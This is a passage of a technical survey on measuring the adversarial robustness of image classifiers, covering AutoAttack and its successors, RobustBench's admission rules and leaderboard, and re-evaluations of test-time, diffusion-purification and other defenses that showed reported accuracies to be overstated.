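Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full set for models suspected of gradient masking. But a tester may not suspect masking when it is present. Square Attack is the only attack in the set that doesn't use gradients, so without it the tester can't compare white-box and black-box results, which might reveal the masking. Running Square Attack on a small sample of images would keep that check with little computation.

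Shortened tests also make published figures harder to compare. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, ran fewer steps and used a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. Accuracy measured on a random sample of 2,500 images has a standard error of nearly one point, so small differences from other papers' results may be due to sampling error. Models tested on the same images can still be compared with one another.

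*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) also shows how to stop PGD early without changing the robust accuracy it measures. Ordinary PGD has a fixed step size and no memory of earlier movement, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same path forever. The paper's version records a short code for each point and stops as soon as a code recurs or it finds an adversarial example. This reduces computation by up to 96%.

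Doldo and colleagues also dispute the advantage of Auto-PGD, which in their tests often did no better than PGD with a fixed step and sometimes did worse. They report that on ImageNet, ordinary PGD usually comes within one percentage point of the full set of attacks. This is consistent with the small average gain in Croce and Hein's comparison. These results don't remove the need for a variety of attacks, because when a search enters a loop, it shows only that this particular run will fail.

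Two papers from 2022 kept the combined test but changed how it allocates computation. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* describes a method that learns promising starting directions for each model and stops attacking images that seem too hard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* replaces Croce and Hein's hand-picked combination with one that a program assembles from AutoAttack's components.

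Another problem with cross-entropy, identified by Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *SDM*, is that a higher loss does not always bring the attack closer to success. In their example, one altered image gave the correct class a probability of 30.25%, but no wrong class exceeded 20.24%, so the model was still right. Another version gave the correct class 34.74% and a wrong class 57.45%, so it fooled the model even though its loss was lower (1.057 compared with 1.196). They found such failures on about 1.5% to 3% of images in tests on six adversarially trained networks.

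The Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) attack works in stages. It first lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages also lower the second-ranked probability, then the third, and so on, so that the leading wrong class can gain. SDM then repeats the cycle to reach examples it may have missed.

Liu and colleagues compared SDM with AutoAttack on eight adversarially trained networks. The table shows their results and those of Xie and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' success rate includes images that the model misclassifies even before the attack, so a higher success rate lowers robust accuracy by the same amount.

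| Attack or set | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Running cost compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PMA with multi-targeted Auto-PGD | 0.02 to 0.15 points lower | 25% |
| All 17 attacks tested by Xie and colleagues | 0.07 to 0.99 points lower | Not given |
| SDM alone | 0.25 points higher on average | 15–20% |
| AutoAttack with SDM in place of Auto-PGD | 0.41 points lower on average | Not given |

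The savings are most useful on large models. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack took 111.92 hours on a single graphics processor and had a success rate of 70.52%. SDM reached 70.31% in 3.12 hours. But SDM lacks some of the simplicity that motivated AutoAttack, because the user has to choose the number of cycles, stages and steps. Liu and colleagues recommend values but warn that new architectures or datasets may need different ones.

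Even with these additions, a tester cannot tell how much more accuracy a larger set of attacks would remove from a particular model. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that this is a basic limitation of AutoAttack. Another is that it uses a fixed amount of computation, so a tester cannot run less of it for a rough answer or more of it for a better one.

They start from a large pool of attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest successful change. Each run therefore gives a curve of robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, not just one figure. As in AttackBench, the target is the lowest curve that the whole pool can produce, which they call the "attack frontier". To build a cheaper set, a program repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack brings the combined curve closest to the frontier for the cost:

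$$\text{gain per query}=\frac{\text{new closeness}-\text{old closeness}}{\text{queries added}}$$

Closeness is an average over a group of models and equals 1 when the set reaches the frontier on all of them. Some attacks run for only 100 or 200 queries because more queries rarely improve their results.

Scionis and colleagues tested the resulting sets on 13 defenses that they had not used to build the sets. Under the ℓ2 distance, a set with 4,000 queries per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries per image. Under ℓ1, the sets matched or beat AutoAttack on eight defenses with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, where most defense papers make their claims, they did so on up to ten.

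A larger query budget can only tighten the estimate, so testers can choose a budget based on how much accuracy they need. As with AttackBench, though, the quality of the frontier is limited by the attacks in the pool.

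## RobustBench: admission rules, re-evaluations and the leaderboard

AutoAttack gives researchers a common test, but papers that use it can still differ in their test images, perturbation budgets and comparison models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) standardized these choices and introduced a public leaderboard based on them. AutoAttack's creators, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, both worked on the project. By 2021 the leaderboard had more than 120 entries, and Bunzel describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

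### Earlier comparisons

NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, hosted competitions in 2017 and 2018 to find the most robust models. Each had a deadline, so it could rank only defenses that existed at the time.

The RobustML website, which had no deadline, listed each defense's robustness claims next to the results of outside researchers who had attacked it. It did not require any standard attack, so a claim stood until someone volunteered to test it. According to Croce and colleagues, this happened too rarely to keep the site up to date.

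Ling and colleagues took a more systematic approach with DEEPSEC, which ran many attacks against many defenses. In a published critique, Nicholas Carlini objected mainly that DEEPSEC averaged results over several attacks instead of reporting the worst case, tested defenses under threat models they had not been trained for, and used excessively large perturbations.

A fourth project ranked models with RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label. The robust accuracies it reported were often higher than those in the defenses' own papers. Every attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, so a figure higher than the original adds no information.

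### Fixed tests and shared models

RobustBench uses three image datasets. It limits perturbations to 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance or 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Separate rankings cover common corruptions, such as noise and blur, which are not adversarial. These rankings score models by their average accuracy over all corruption types and severities.

The organizers run AutoAttack on each model themselves rather than rely on the figures in its paper. Researchers entering a model need a public paper describing their method and must share the trained model with the organizers, though not necessarily with the public. An entry can appear temporarily without the model if the researchers have run AutoAttack, but the organizers mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

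The leaderboard has two columns for robust accuracy. The first gives the AutoAttack result, and the second gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has found, including adaptive attacks by outsiders. In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 model had 66.58% in the first column and 66.56% in the second, because its developers had also run another attack, which fooled the model on two more of the 10,000 test images. The second column lets RobustBench use the results of adaptive attacks without requiring one for every model.

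RobustBench also offers many of the models for download, with more than 80 available by 2021. This helps people who design attacks as well as those who design defenses. Researchers had usually tested new ℓ∞ attacks on the same two defenses, one of them the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 version of that network, the best attack beat the second best by only 0.03 percentage points, or three images. Croce and colleagues warned that attacks might be overfitting to these two defenses, and a larger collection of models makes such overfitting easier to detect.

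### Three admission rules

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- They always give the same output for the same input.
- They do not run an optimization loop while classifying.

The admission rules roughly match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified in 2018: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack works reliably on models that break these rules, so each such model needs its own adaptive attack.

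When a defense has zero gradients, evaluators can use gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker than gradient-based ones, or Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which needs a suitable differentiable approximation for each defense. Croce and colleagues also knew of no defense that relied only on zero gradients and was competitive with the best models.

Averaging gradients over random draws often works against a randomized model, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that it can be insufficient. Robust accuracy also means something slightly different for a randomized model than for a deterministic one, because a randomized model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Attacks on models with optimization loops usually combine several hand-designed losses.

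Croce and colleagues chose reliable evaluation over accepting every defense. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded models.

Under the admission rules, the leaderboard measures progress only among models that AutoAttack can handle. A defense may be missing because it is useless or because it is hard to test, and readers can't tell which from the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and even help to prove it, but the rules exclude randomized models. The one in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* is therefore ineligible whether or not its reported accuracy is right.

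Designers of unusual defenses still have to write their own tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* adds a component to adversarially trained models that compares an image's features with typical features for each class. The component partly recalculates these typical features from the model's predictions on the current batch of images. A tiny change to an image can therefore change them abruptly, which defeats ordinary gradient attacks. The paper acknowledges this and runs AutoAttack on several smoother substitute models to find adversarial examples. The resulting accuracy depends on how well the substitutes imitate the defense, so it is not directly comparable with a leaderboard entry.

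### When Square Attack does too well

A model can follow all three rules and still mask its gradients. The k-Winners-Take-All defense by Xiao and colleagues is deterministic, has no loop and usually has non-zero gradients, but these gradients are misleading.

The defense had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop, a sign of gradient masking, so Croce and colleagues ran it from 30 random starts instead of one. Accuracy then fell to 7.40%.

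They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set) beyond what the white-box attacks achieved. The leaderboard marks such a result as potentially unreliable, and the organizers run additional attacks and invite others to do the same. In 2021, k-Winners-Take-All was the only entry with this mark.

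Even 7.40% is probably too high, because Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack had reduced a version of the same defense to 0.16%. The warning also depends on Square Attack working, because if a defense stops both Square Attack and the gradient attacks, their results will agree and no warning will appear.

### What the collected models showed

Most of the models came from papers at leading conferences, but Croce and colleagues found that the robust accuracy reported in several of them was much too high, as Croce and Hein's earlier tests had suggested.

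The best entries were all variants of adversarial training with PGD, improved by using extra training data, stopping training early, or averaging the network's weights during training. Extra data raised both clean and robust accuracy, so the leaderboard marks models that used it. Otherwise, a reader might credit a new training method with an improvement that came from the additional images.

Having the models in one place also let researchers study their other properties. Most of the ℓ∞ models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their predicted probabilities implied. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Robustness also varied between classes and was particularly poor for deer. More robust models tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on new photographs collected in a similar way to the original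 test set.

### The CIFAR-10 record

The record at 8/255 has risen by almost nine points since early 2021. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set the latest record in *MeanSparse* by modifying the previous record-holding model, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Groups led by Gowal, Rebuffi, Wang and Peng set the earlier records in the table.

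| Year | Model | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Adversarial training with extra data | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | Improved data augmentation | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Better synthetic training images | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Modified network architecture | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | Better balance of model size and data, and more computation | 73.71% |
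| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | Filter added after training | 75.28% |

The 2020 and 2021 figures are the lowest that any attack had found, and the others are AutoAttack results. In July 2026, Bunzel still listed Amini and colleagues' model as the most robust and noted that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. The record has therefore stood for about two years, perhaps partly because nobody has added newer models.

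Amini and colleagues' filter takes an adversarially trained network and removes small variations inside it. It acts on each value *z* just before an activation function, using the mean μ of that feature over the training set:

$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |z-\mu|\le\tau\\ z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold τ is a fixed fraction of the feature's standard deviation. The idea is that values near the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit small changes to them. Adding the filter to Bartoldson and colleagues' model raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 points.

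The filter's output is constant near the mean, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients and could explain the improvement against white-box attacks. The model is still eligible for RobustBench because its gradients are not zero everywhere.

To check the improvement, they tested the filter on a much smaller adversarially trained network. Under Square Attack, the filter raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. This is some evidence of a real benefit, although Square Attack was much weaker than the gradient attacks on this network.

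They also designed an adaptive version of PGD that penalizes changes the filter would remove. It reduced the filtered network's accuracy to 53.56%, compared with 53.89% under ordinary 50-step PGD and 51.56% for the network without the filter. But Auto-PGD had reduced the same filtered network to 50.37%. The adaptive attack was therefore weaker than a standard one, and its description does not mention BPDA, the usual way to handle missing gradients. This test gives little assurance that the 75.28% record would hold under a well-designed adaptive attack.

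### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues set their record after studying how robustness depends on the size of the network and the amount of training data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted several formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic images, one formula for the loss under attack reduces to:

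$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and *A*, *B*, *E*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects *E*. Poorer synthetic images raise *E*, so they limit how robust a network can become.

According to the formulas, the earlier record-holding network by Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images and reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network. They then set the 73.71% record by training a larger network on 500 million images.

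They predict that accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with the same techniques would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. This extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained and assumes no improvement in training methods.

To find out whether a perfect score was possible, three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 test images that the team's best network had misclassified under AutoAttack. The team estimated human accuracy at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right.

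Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images to be invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. One example is a horse that no longer looks like one after the attack. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made a different object appear, and most of the human viewers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The higher figure may be too high, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has found one adversarial example. Another example within the budget could fool the network and still look like the original object. To remove an image from the test fairly, someone would have to show that no such example exists.

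### The loss of clean accuracy

Bunzel points out that papers on robust models rarely compare the models' clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network. VanillaBench makes this comparison for 186 models in four RobustBench rankings, using ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

| Ranking | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Highest robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
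|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.52 points |

The loss is greatest on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but the same number of images. For about half of the models, Bunzel used a figure from a related architecture because nobody had published one for the exact architecture. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points, but this covers just ten models.

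The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than average. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the ten most robust have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. That is still almost six points below the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.50%, and the loss applies whether or not anyone attacks the model.

All four of the highest robust accuracies belong to models that use Amini and colleagues' filter, so any weakness in the filter's evaluation would affect the top of every ranking in the table.

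### Whether the budget is realistic

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at the benchmark's budget of 8/255 changes images so much that a simple detector would catch them. They also doubt that results on small images like those in CIFAR-10 carry over to larger ones.

Their detector converts an image, or the network's internal response to it, into a pattern of frequencies and uses a standard classifier to look for traces of an attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector:

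$$\text{success under detection}=\text{attack success rate}\times\text{share of attacks missed}$$

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network every time, but one version of the detector that used only the images caught every adversarial example. Two older attacks, DeepFool and a Carlini-Wagner attack, also fooled the network every time, but the same type of detector missed 53.33% and 42.67% of their examples, respectively. On ImageNet images, it missed 11.00% of AutoAttack's examples at 32 × 32 pixels and 4.33% at 64 × 64.

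Lorenz and colleagues tested a network that had no adversarial training. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest change that fools the network, which is tiny on such a network. AutoAttack looks for any change within the budget that fools the network, without minimizing its size. The experiment therefore shows that AutoAttack's examples are easy to notice, but not that an attacker would need such large changes. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and found that AutoAttack still did worse than the other attacks.

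They also did not adapt AutoAttack to evade the detector, although Carlini and Wagner had beaten all ten detectors in their 2017 study with such adaptations.

Croce and colleagues took their perturbation budgets from earlier research, which had chosen them so that an image's correct label should stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 invalid images suggest that it sometimes does not. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

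The objection still influences how some researchers test models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers in general, cites Lorenz and colleagues among its reasons for leaving AutoAttack out of its main tests. It uses the one-step attack and PGD instead, partly because AutoAttack reduces nearly every model without robust training to below 10% accuracy. Weaker attacks separate these models, but the differences may reflect how well each model resists a weak attack rather than its robustness.

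A different response is to test more kinds of change, as MultiRobustBench does by evaluating CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. These include attacks bounded by the usual distance limits and attacks that shift colours, distort shapes or alter the image through JPEG compression. It ranks models once by their average result across the attacks and once by their worst result. A model that does well only under the ℓ∞ attack it trained against should rank low in the worst-result ranking.

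## Defenses that a fixed attack measures badly

Researchers have often published AutoAttack results for their own defenses that use randomness or run an optimization loop, although RobustBench's rules exclude such models. When others later re-tested many of these defenses with better-suited attacks, they usually measured much lower robust accuracy.

### Defenses that optimize at test time

Before making a prediction, an adaptive test-time defense runs a small optimization for each input, which changes either the input ("purification") or the network's weights or internal values. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine such defenses, most of them from leading conferences. They gave the attacker access to everything except the state of the random number generator. They also tested the underlying network without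 the test-time step and compared running times.

| What the defense does at test time | Running time compared with the underlying network | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Underlying network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the network's internal values | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
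| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes two altered copies of the image agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Moves the image until a second network judges it clean | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Lowers a detector's estimate that the image is adversarial | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores structure shared by altered copies of the image | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
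| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The figures are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except in the second row, where the budget is 2/255. The 34.5% in that row comes from a repeat of the original attack, and the designers had reported 50%. Five of the nine defenses started from a network that was already robust. None of the five improved it, four made it slightly worse, and all five took longer to run.

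Some of the overestimates came from a default setting in AutoAttack. Several designers had run AutoAttack on the underlying network and fed the results to the full defense. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails, so against a robust network most of the supposed adversarial examples are clean images. The defense in the first row had 60.9% accuracy on this test. Croce and colleagues instead used Auto-PGD and kept all the altered images, including those that had not fooled the underlying network, which reduced accuracy to 52.2%.

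The defense in the fourth row takes two gradient steps that make the network more confident in whatever class it already predicts, so it cannot correct a wrong prediction. But raising confidence almost everywhere flattens the loss, which hampers both gradient attacks and Square Attack, so RobustBench's warning might not appear. Under RayS, which uses only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defense. Adversarial examples made on the underlying network reduced it to 63.7% in both cases.

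The slowest defense needed a modified Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The simplest version ignores the optimization loop and uses the gradient at the final purified image. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at the final and intermediate images, which pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong answer. The defense in the last row didn't need BPDA because its real gradient was available. Attacking with that gradient, averaged over 200 random draws, cut accuracy to half the reported figure.

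### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean a classifier's inputs. Their defense, DiffPure, first mixes the input *xₐ* with random noise ε:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

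A larger *t\** means a smaller α and more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, each with fresh randomness, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The added noise should mask the attacker's small change but leave the object recognizable.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images and reported 70.64% robust accuracy at 8/255. That was more than five points above the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data.

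A gradient-based attack on diffusion-based purification requires the gradient through every denoising step. This gradient can vanish or explode, as in any long loop. Each step also draws fresh noise, so the gradient is correct only for one sequence of draws. Computing it directly requires storing the network's internal values at every step, which can exceed a graphics processor's memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier automatic attacks on this defense to these three problems.

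Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead used a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that they could compute the gradient directly. Under PGD with 20 random draws averaged at each step, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate gradients. Even with the surrogate gradients, AutoAttack was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 63.60%.

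BPDA did worst, at 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to BPDA's usual stand-in for the defense, a function that returns its input unchanged. That function is close to JPEG compression or blurring, but a diffusion model makes larger structural changes even to a clean image.

Later attacks used the gradient of the full process. *ADBM* (2024) reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%, compared with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method and the 71.29% that Nie and colleagues had reported with a larger classifier. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) used checkpointing, which saves only the image and the random noise at each step and recalculates the step's internal values during the backward pass. This doubles the running time but keeps GPU memory use constant.

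| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* (larger classifier) | Full gradients | 45.83% |
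| Du and colleagues | PGD, exact gradients | 41.76% |

On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy from a reported 40.93% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.39% to 34% with another, although they used only 100 images. They also attacked a purifier that takes 1,500 steps guided by an energy-based model and had a reported accuracy of 54.90% under BPDA. They retrained it with smoother activation functions, which left its accuracy at 49.80% under BPDA, and then reduced it to 6.08% with exact gradients.

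### Counting results when the answer varies

Even with exact gradients, the measured accuracy depends on how the tester handles random answers. Du and colleagues treat the defense as a single classifier that averages its scores over all possible purifications *T(x)*:

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{T}\left[f(T(x))\right]$$

They approximate this average with 50 purifications per image. With only one purification per image, DiffPure's accuracy on the same 60 adversarial images ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% over three trials.

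A tester can overstate an attack's success against a randomized defense by counting the attack as successful as soon as the model fails on one random draw. *DiffAttack* reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran that attack and checked each saved image with 50 purifications, they measured 61.57% accuracy.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, raise the opposite concern. If the defense purifies an image only once before answering, an attacker can submit the same image again and hope for a better draw. For an image that fools the defense with probability *q* each time, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

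$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With *q* = 0.1, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. Kassis and colleagues conclude that diffusion-based purification "collapses" when the test accounts for randomness and resubmission. *DiffHammer* also argues that averaging gradients over all draws can weaken an attack, and its own attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to exploit.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness. The number of attempts an evaluation should allow depends on the threat model. A single attempt may be realistic if the system locks out a user after one failure, but not if anyone can upload the same image repeatedly. A defender can reduce the risk from repeated uploads by averaging many purifications before answering, but this takes many times the computation.

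The computation required already discourages thorough testing. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps took two days on two data-centre graphics processors and reduced estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%.

Papers on newer defenses still use different tests. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim in using PGD averaged over 20 draws. *PurSAMERE* (2026) compares purification methods under BPDA and reports an average accuracy of 66.23% across three distance measures. BPDA overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by about 40 points, so the *PurSAMERE* result needs checking with the purifier's real gradients.

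### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Randomness can defeat a fixed attack even when the defense has no long loop. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed such a defense, which makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines class scores from several layers of one network. The combining rule, CrossMax, subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all that class's scores. It returns the third-highest resulting score for each class. This limits the influence of any one layer, but the gradient then passes through only a few scores at a time.

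The paper claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. An attack with no perturbation limit that targeted the class "cat" also gave the image cat-like features, as often happens with robust models.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained models with the defense's released code. The models' robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Adapted attacks, run on 100 images from each dataset, reduced it to 10.9% and 13.6%. The group, which included AutoAttack's creators, Croce and Hein, concluded that AutoAttack alone is not sufficient.

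On CIFAR-10, PGD with 500 steps left accuracy at 54.0%. Replacing CrossMax with a simple average while generating the adversarial examples made the largest difference, reducing accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over random draws reduced it to 27.5%, and other changes, including more draws and a different loss, brought it to 11.3%. Zimmermann and colleagues' test with planted examples would have exposed the original attack's weakness, since it found only 60% of them and the pass mark is 95%.

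The first version of the re-evaluation also contained an error. It ran the attack in stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations were up to ten times too large. Fort found the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

### Sabre

Diallo and Patras presented Sabre at a leading security conference in 2024. The defense filters an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They reported 89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against the best attack in an evaluation that included AutoAttack.

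Some of the reported results could not have come from a working attack. Accuracy was about 92.66% at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image the same grey. On a dataset of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20-step PGD.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traced the problem to one line of the evaluation code. The line applied BPDA to the filter, which was already differentiable, and so discarded a useful gradient. Removing BPDA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

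The designers then released three revised versions of the code, and Carlini attacked each of them:

- The second version rounded the input with a function whose gradient pointed the wrong way. Using BPDA for this function reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% on a model that Carlini had trained. On MNIST, where the rounding left only black and white, the attack succeeded 21% of the time, compared with a published 13% for such rounding alone.
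- The third version rounded with no gradient at all. Skipping the rounding while generating the adversarial examples reduced accuracy to 0%.
- The fourth version did not round, and ordinary PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Reversing the direction of PGD's steps reduced accuracy to 4%.

Diallo and Patras replied that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several attacks for each input. AutoAttack works this way, but its gradient-based components depend on the gradients the code gives them. They had left attacks made specifically for Sabre to future work.

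### Defenses that fit the test

A defense can also match an assumption built into the standard test. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DUCAT, a method meant to reduce the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. DUCAT adds a dummy class for each of the *K* real classes. The network learns to label clean pictures of dogs "dog" and altered ones mainly "dummy dog". The system then converts "dummy dog" back to "dog" before giving its answer.

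AutoAttack tries to raise the logit of any other class above that of the correct class *y*. The easiest one to raise is often the dummy class *y* + *K*, which the system converts back to the right answer. To cause a real mistake, an attack must instead satisfy

$$\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i>\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})$$

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attacks the correct class and its dummy together, giving more weight to whichever has the higher logit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reduced the accuracy of one DUCAT model to 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack. The accuracy of two other versions fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. On the first model, DAWA reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did within three steps.

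Yu and colleagues say these defenses strategically exploit the test. The DUCAT paper gives a different motive, and the mismatch could be accidental. However, DUCAT's designers kept the conversion outside the part of the program that computes gradients and counted this as another obstacle for attackers. An attacker who knows the conversion rule can include it in the loss.

Selection can produce a similar fit without anyone intending it. Suppose a researcher tries many variants of a defense and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score. The measured accuracy of variant *i* is its true robust accuracy *rᵢ* plus the amount *gᵢ* by which the attack overestimates it:

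$$\text{measured}_i=r_i+g_i,\qquad g_i\ge 0$$

Choosing the variant with the highest total favours a large overestimate *gᵢ* as well as high robustness *rᵢ*. For example, if 20 variants are equally robust and their overestimates vary roughly normally with a standard deviation of two points, the winner scores on average 3.7 points above the mean. Testing the chosen variant with an attack not used in development would help reveal this selection bias.

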